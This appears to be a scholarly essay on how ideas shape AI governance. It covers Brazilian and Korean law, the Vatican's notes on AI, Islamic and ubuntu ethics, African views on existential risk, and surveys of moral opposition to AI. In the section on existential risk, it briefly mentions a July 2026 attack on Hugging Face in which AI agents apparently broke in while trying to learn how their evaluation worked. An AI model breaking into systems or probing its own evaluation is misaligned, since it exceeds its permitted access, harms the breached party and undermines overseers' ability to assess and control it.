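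The best Korean evidence of influence is a formal comment from the human rights commission, not from scholars. The commission asked lawmakers to delete "allow first, regulate later", and they did. Activist groups had asked for the same thing, so the deletion can't be attributed to the commission alone.

Citations are less informative in both countries. The Brazilian commission's final report fills 912 pages of the Senate's official gazette, and the Senate's transcript of the handover describes the material behind it as a fairly complete map of thinking on the subject in Brazil and abroad. Inclusion in such a large collection is weak evidence of a source's influence. In South Korea, the ministry named three sources for its guidelines on companies' duties, none of them an academic article: a Korean standards body, an American risk framework and the EU's AI Act.

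Brazil and South Korea both borrowed wording from abroad, which is the easiest evidence of foreign influence to check. Park traces "high-impact" to a Canadian bill that expired 11 days after the Korean act passed. The Korean duties for the most powerful AI systems draw partly on SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill. The Korean ministry has also said it will revise its guideline on impact assessments once the EU publishes a template for its own assessments.

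Local scholars can still influence a law that borrows its wording, because someone has to choose what to borrow. In Brazil, scholars made many of those choices. They took the bans from Europe, replaced a term that would have confused Brazilians and added rights that the European proposal lacked. A reader who only compared the texts would attribute most of the draft to the EU and overlook the scholars' role in deciding which parts suited Brazil.

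## Moral danger in theology and African philosophy

Most of the rules discussed so far are meant to make AI less likely to harm someone. Theologians and philosophers often object to uses of AI that work as intended. They may accept that a chatbot comforts a lonely man without damaging his health, and still think he has lost something important. Writers on digital colonialism and student cheating use moral language too, but theologians and philosophers usually explain what the wrong is, which makes their reasoning easier to check.

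### What the Vatican means by intelligence

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* ("ancient and new") is a note from the Church's departments for doctrine and for culture and education, published with Pope Francis's approval on January 28, 2025. In a commentary also titled *Antiqua et nova*, the social ethicist Alexander Filipović describes the note as a summary of earlier statements on AI by the pope and Vatican authorities.

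The Vatican's argument begins with the definition of intelligence. AI researchers usually call a system intelligent if it produces the right responses, however it does so. The Vatican regards human intelligence as a faculty of the whole person. It follows the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas in distinguishing *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, from *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgment. In its view, human intelligence also depends on having a body, develops in relationships and seeks what is true and good. People learn from an illness or a reconciliation in a way that, according to the note, no device working only with data can match.

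On this view AI can perform tasks but cannot think, although a footnote allows that it does "calculative thinking". Another footnote adds that even a future AGI that appeared truly intelligent would still be merely functional. This position is a philosophical claim about what intelligence is, so no achievement by a machine could refute it. Some of the note's other claims are easier to challenge. For example, the note attributes AI's limits partly to the lack of a body, and an engineer might respond by building a robot that learns from touch and movement.

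The Vatican worries that anyone who thinks of human intelligence as a set of tasks may start to value human beings for the tasks they can perform, and an unconscious patient would then count for very little. The note bases human dignity on creation in the image of God, so dignity never depends on ability. A reader who rejects the theology can still share the worry. Better software reduces most of the risks discussed in medical journals, such as a wrong diagnosis, but it makes the comparison between people and machines more tempting.

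The passage on social scoring contains both kinds of objection. The Vatican warns that the data behind such scores may reflect prejudice, a problem that better data could fix. It also objects that a person's past should not take away the chance to change and that algorithms must not exclude mercy and forgiveness, which would apply even to a perfectly accurate score.

### Companions and idols

The Vatican calls AI "a tool, not a person" and complains that people who work on AI use language that blurs the line between the two. A footnote explains that its own text uses human terms for AI only figuratively. It says everyone should avoid misrepresenting AI as a person, and calls doing so for fraud a grave ethical violation. It also fears that children who are used to chatbots will come to see teachers as mere dispensers of information, a prediction that researchers could test.

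According to the note, AI can simulate empathy but cannot feel it, and people who substitute chatbots for relationships with God and other people end up with a "lifeless image". China's rules on companion chatbots cover some of the same products but focus on dependence and manipulation. Chinese regulators would be largely satisfied if a user could leave at any time. The Vatican would still object if the chatbot had replaced a friend, though it welcomes AI that helps people connect with each other.

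The warning about idolatry is the most distinctively religious part of the Vatican's note. The Vatican thinks AI may be even more seductive than the idols of the Bible, which have mouths but do not speak, because AI can speak or at least appears to. It also argues that people who turn to AI as a being greater than themselves are really worshipping humanity, because people design AI, supply its training material and sustain it with their labor. The Marxist Liu Weibing reached a similar view of AI from the idea of collective labor, but Liu blames capital for the illusion, while the Vatican blames a loss of contact with God.

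### What the Vatican writes about existential risk

The note discusses existential risk in its section on war, where it says some AI researchers fear that a technology able to kill with precision could soon threaten whole regions or even humanity. It agrees that this "demands serious attention" but considers the misuse of AI by malicious people more pressing. It describes AI as "an extension of human power" and says history gives enough evidence of what people do with power.

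This account leaves little room for a system that does something its developers did not want. An earlier passage comes closer, with a warning that human control may weaken as AI learns more independently. It also raises the question of how to make sure that AI systems work for people's good and not against them, which specialists call the alignment problem. But the passage still rests on the assumption that AI systems ultimately pursue goals humans have assigned. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this assumption poorly, since nobody assigned the agents a break-in. The agents were apparently trying to learn how their evaluation worked, and people had designed that evaluation, but this link to human goals would not have helped anyone predict the attack.

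The clearest moral limit concerns autonomous weapons. The note quotes Pope Francis: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." The note also gives practical reasons, such as the danger of an arms race, but the prohibition does not depend on them, so it would still apply if a machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

Pope Leo XIV has since written *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on protecting the human person in the time of AI. An encyclical is a papal letter with more authority than a departmental note. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on workers in the industrial age. The date suggests that he sees AI as a question of social justice comparable to industrial labor. In July, The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo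 XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI* reported that the encyclical was still influencing debate outside the Church.

### The aims of the law in Islamic scholarship

When scripture doesn't mention a technology, Muslim jurists can reason from the aims of Islamic law, the *maqasid*. The theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, listed five things the law protects: religion, life, intellect, offspring and property. A jurist asks which of these a practice protects or damages, and how seriously. Something essential to one of the five aims outranks a convenience. For example, an AI tutor that left students unable to reason would damage the intellect, and the time it saved them would not justify that harm.

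*Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023), by the legal scholar Ezieddin Elmahjub, applies this tradition to AI through the related concept of *maslaha*, roughly the good or the public interest. Elmahjub finds that Islamic law supports two ways of understanding it. The first allows a government to build AI to bring the greatest benefit. The second holds that duties limit what anyone may do, so benefit alone cannot justify a use of AI.

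Al-Ghazali's judgment on a sinking ship shows how duties can limit the pursuit of benefit. He held that the passengers may not throw one person overboard, even if it is the only way to save the rest and they draw lots to choose who. By the same reasoning, a driverless car should not swerve into a bystander to save its five passengers, although an engineer who only counted lives would program it to do so.

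Al-Ghazali allowed an exception when an enemy army uses Muslim prisoners as human shields. The defenders may shoot if the whole community, including the prisoners, would otherwise perish. The benefit must be essential, certain and universal. Preventing human extinction would be essential and universal, but forecasts of an AI catastrophe differ too much for anyone to call the danger certain. A jurist who followed al-Ghazali strictly could therefore support ordinary precautions against extinction but not the sacrifice of innocent people to prevent it. Al-Ghazali's test also shows that moral reasoning about danger can take probability into account.

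### Ubuntu and relational personhood

Ubuntu is a southern African ethic often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Sabelo Mhlambi, a computer scientist, applied it to AI in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020). Mhlambi argues that AI inherited a Western idea of the person as a rational individual. Europeans had used that idea to deny full status to women and colonized peoples, whom they considered less rational. Ubuntu bases personhood on relationships, so a machine does not become a person by reasoning well. Mhlambi also criticizes automated decision systems for excluding communities from their design, treating people's digital lives as a commodity and concentrating power in a few hands.

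An account based on individual rights can miss harm to relationships. Suppose a lender scores loan applicants partly by whether their phone contacts repay their debts. Every applicant consents, the scores are accurate and no data leak. People soon learn that calling a poor cousin lowers their score, so they stop calling. Individual rights do cover part of this, since the cousin never consented to the use of his number. But no one has a right to a cousin's phone calls, so a regulator who checks only for violated rights would overlook the weakening of families, which is the central harm under ubuntu.

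Some African philosophers do not want ubuntu to guide modern societies. In *The End of Ubuntu* (2013), written before Mhlambi's paper, Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued that South Africa's new elite had promoted ubuntu for political purposes, and that ubuntu suits small, close-knit communities whose members live in similar ways. The second point is a serious problem for AI policy because a chatbot company serves millions of strangers. Thaddeus Metz replied in *Just the Beginning for Ubuntu* (2014) that ubuntu can still be a good ethical theory. Metz is more convincing on the political objection, since elites have also misused the language of human rights.

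Relational accounts have another difficulty. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that people acquire personhood gradually within a community and can fail to achieve it. If so, someone whom the community rejects might have a weaker claim to protection from AI. The Vatican's account avoids this difficulty because it holds that an unconscious patient has the same dignity as a village leader.

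A relational account can also extend moral standing to machines. *The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (2022), by Nancy Jecker, Caesar Atuire and Martin Odei Ajei, compares robots in two novels. Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, cares for a sick girl. Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is intelligent but lacks close social ties. The article argues that Klara has the greater moral standing under ubuntu. Ubuntu therefore does not settle whether a companion chatbot is an impostor or a family member. The article's argument is one of the few openly anthropomorphic ones in this literature, and it starts from the caring relationships that the Vatican thinks a machine can only simulate.

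### African scholars on existential risk

African scholars, like others, disagree about existential risk. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), Cecil Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan, of the ILINA Program in Nairobi, take seriously the concern that highly capable AI could pursue goals that conflict with human values and cause a global catastrophe. They object to the assumption that only the United States, China and Europe can do much about this risk, and argue that some countries in the Global South, and coalitions of them, could have considerable influence.

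Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist who works in the United States, rejects much of the thinking behind the debate about AI risk. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to ideologies they connect with 20th-century eugenics. They argue that companies use the language of safety to escape accountability for present harms. Their strongly moralized account may explain why some people find AGI attractive, but we cannot infer from it whether AGI would be dangerous, because people with bad motives can build a dangerous machine or correctly predict one.

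Atuire, a Ghanaian philosopher, takes a position between these two. He was one of the bioethicists discussed earlier who criticized "robot apocalypse" warnings but wanted existential risk considered alongside other urgent problems. He thus changes the priority of the danger without redefining it. Ubuntu could support a redefinition, under which a people that lost its language and its bonds would have suffered an existential catastrophe even if every member survived. That would recognize a real loss but make the term much less useful for discussing extinction. These authors are too few to show which position is most common in Africa.

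### How many people object whatever the benefits

For *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues studied the public's moral opposition to AI by analyzing American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and surveying representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. The headlines moralized AI about as much as genetically modified food and vaccines. According to the team's summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), the study covered 69,890 headlines, and moralization rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

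Between 6 and 44 percent of participants opposed AI outright, depending on the survey and the use. Most of these opponents said that their view would not change whatever the consequences. If "most" means more than half in each case, then regardless of the benefits, 3 to 6 percent of participants would object to the least controversial use and 22 to 44 percent to the most controversial one. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, based on two studies, also found that most participants did not oppose AI.

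The team invited some participants back, one group after 75 days and the other after 573, for a task in which using AI could benefit them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42 percent less. The survey answers are therefore related to behavior, though general distrust of technology companies could cause both the moral objections and the avoidance.

Opinions about different uses of AI were also correlated. People who objected to AI art were more likely to object to AI legal tools, and a statistical model with a single general attitude fitted the answers best. The team concludes that opponents often start from a moral feeling and find practical reasons afterward. They write in their summary that when someone gives several weak reasons against AI, "You're watching someone feel." This goes too far, because a consistent principle would also produce similar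 answers across uses, and people often state a principle badly. People asked to imagine that AI has proved safe may also not believe it.

*Why (not) use AI?* (2025), a study of how people justify their views on particular uses of AI, counts both appealing to a rule and weighing costs and benefits as forms of reasoning. This is the better approach, because "never deceive a patient" is a reason even if the person who gives it ignores the consequences.

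Research on jobs suggests that absolute objections to AI are concentrated in a few areas. Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. They collected 23,570 ratings, or ten per person, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). The public supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with current AI, and 58 percent if AI clearly outperformed people at lower cost. A small group of occupations, including childcare workers, therapists and clergy, remained off-limits however good the AI was. Many Americans evidently share some of the Vatican's view of relationships, at least about care and worship.

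None of this research shows what scholars think, because the participants were members of the American public. No one gave the same questions to a sample of theologians, Muslim jurists or African philosophers. Scholars might be more consistent than the public, or they might just be better at finding reasons for what they already feel. Even if a survey showed that they were only better at finding reasons, it would not refute their arguments. A reader can still check whether an individual article's conclusion depends on the practical harms it cites. For example, if an author calls AI companions dangerous because they increase loneliness, evidence that they reduce it should change the conclusion.

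### When to weigh a wrong against benefits

The best case for moralized framing is that cost-benefit analysis can justify things that should never happen. If assigning every citizen a permanent score would slightly reduce crime, such an analysis might favor it, because the harm to people condemned by an old mistake would be small compared with the total benefit. A strict rule protects those people. It also helps when companies control the evidence, because a regulator who has to prove harm case by case may lose to a company with more data and better lawyers.

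A firm rule can also hide how much danger there is. The Vatican condemns deception by AI in education and in sexual relationships, but deceptions of both kinds range from trivial to devastating. Calling them all immoral doesn't help a regulator with ten inspectors decide where to send them. An absolute objection can also lead to deaths, for example if a hospital holds that machines should not judge patients and so refuses a program that detects cancers its doctors miss. The Vatican does not make this objection, and it welcomes many uses of AI.

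Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, asks whether an absolute moral objection to AI is reasonable. According to an introduction by her doctoral supervisor, Michael Inzlicht, she agrees that such an objection could be reasonable but questions whether it is, given what we know about AI. The question is easier to answer for particular uses than for AI as a whole. There is a strong case for never letting a machine decide alone to kill someone, but a very weak one for never letting it translate a menu. Moral language adds almost nothing to the debate about extinction, because nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, and the disagreement is about how likely it is and which precautions would work.

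### From ubuntu to the African Union's strategy

In July 2024, the African Union's Executive Council, made up of ministers from its member states, endorsed a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy for 2025 to 2030. The strategy focuses on five areas: AI's benefits, African capabilities, risks, investment and cooperation. It mostly frames AI in terms of development, with governments pursuing benefits while limiting harms. Its goals also include AI that reflects African cultures and languages. The strategy is not binding law and depends on national governments to carry it out.

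The strategy's appeal to African values is weak evidence that philosophers such as Mhlambi influenced it, because ubuntu was already part of African public life. South Africa's interim constitution used the word in 1993, 27 years before Mhlambi's paper. The AU's communications ministers endorsed the strategy in June 2024, but their endorsement doesn't show whose ideas it contains.

A better-documented route is UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which the strategy cites and which nearly every African government had already adopted. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, chaired the expert group that wrote its first draft, which gave her more access than ordinary members such as Zeng Yi had.

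Ubuntu is a likely source for some of the recommendation's wording. Under the value of peaceful, just and interconnected societies, the recommendation states that "every human belongs to a greater whole". In *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999), the South African archbishop Desmond Tutu wrote that a person with ubuntu has the self-assurance of knowing that he or she "belongs in a greater whole". The phrase is not rare enough to prove borrowing by itself, but it comes with the same idea about human interdependence, in a text drafted under a South African philosopher. The link to the African Union's strategy is weaker, because its drafters could have cited the long recommendation without caring about that sentence.
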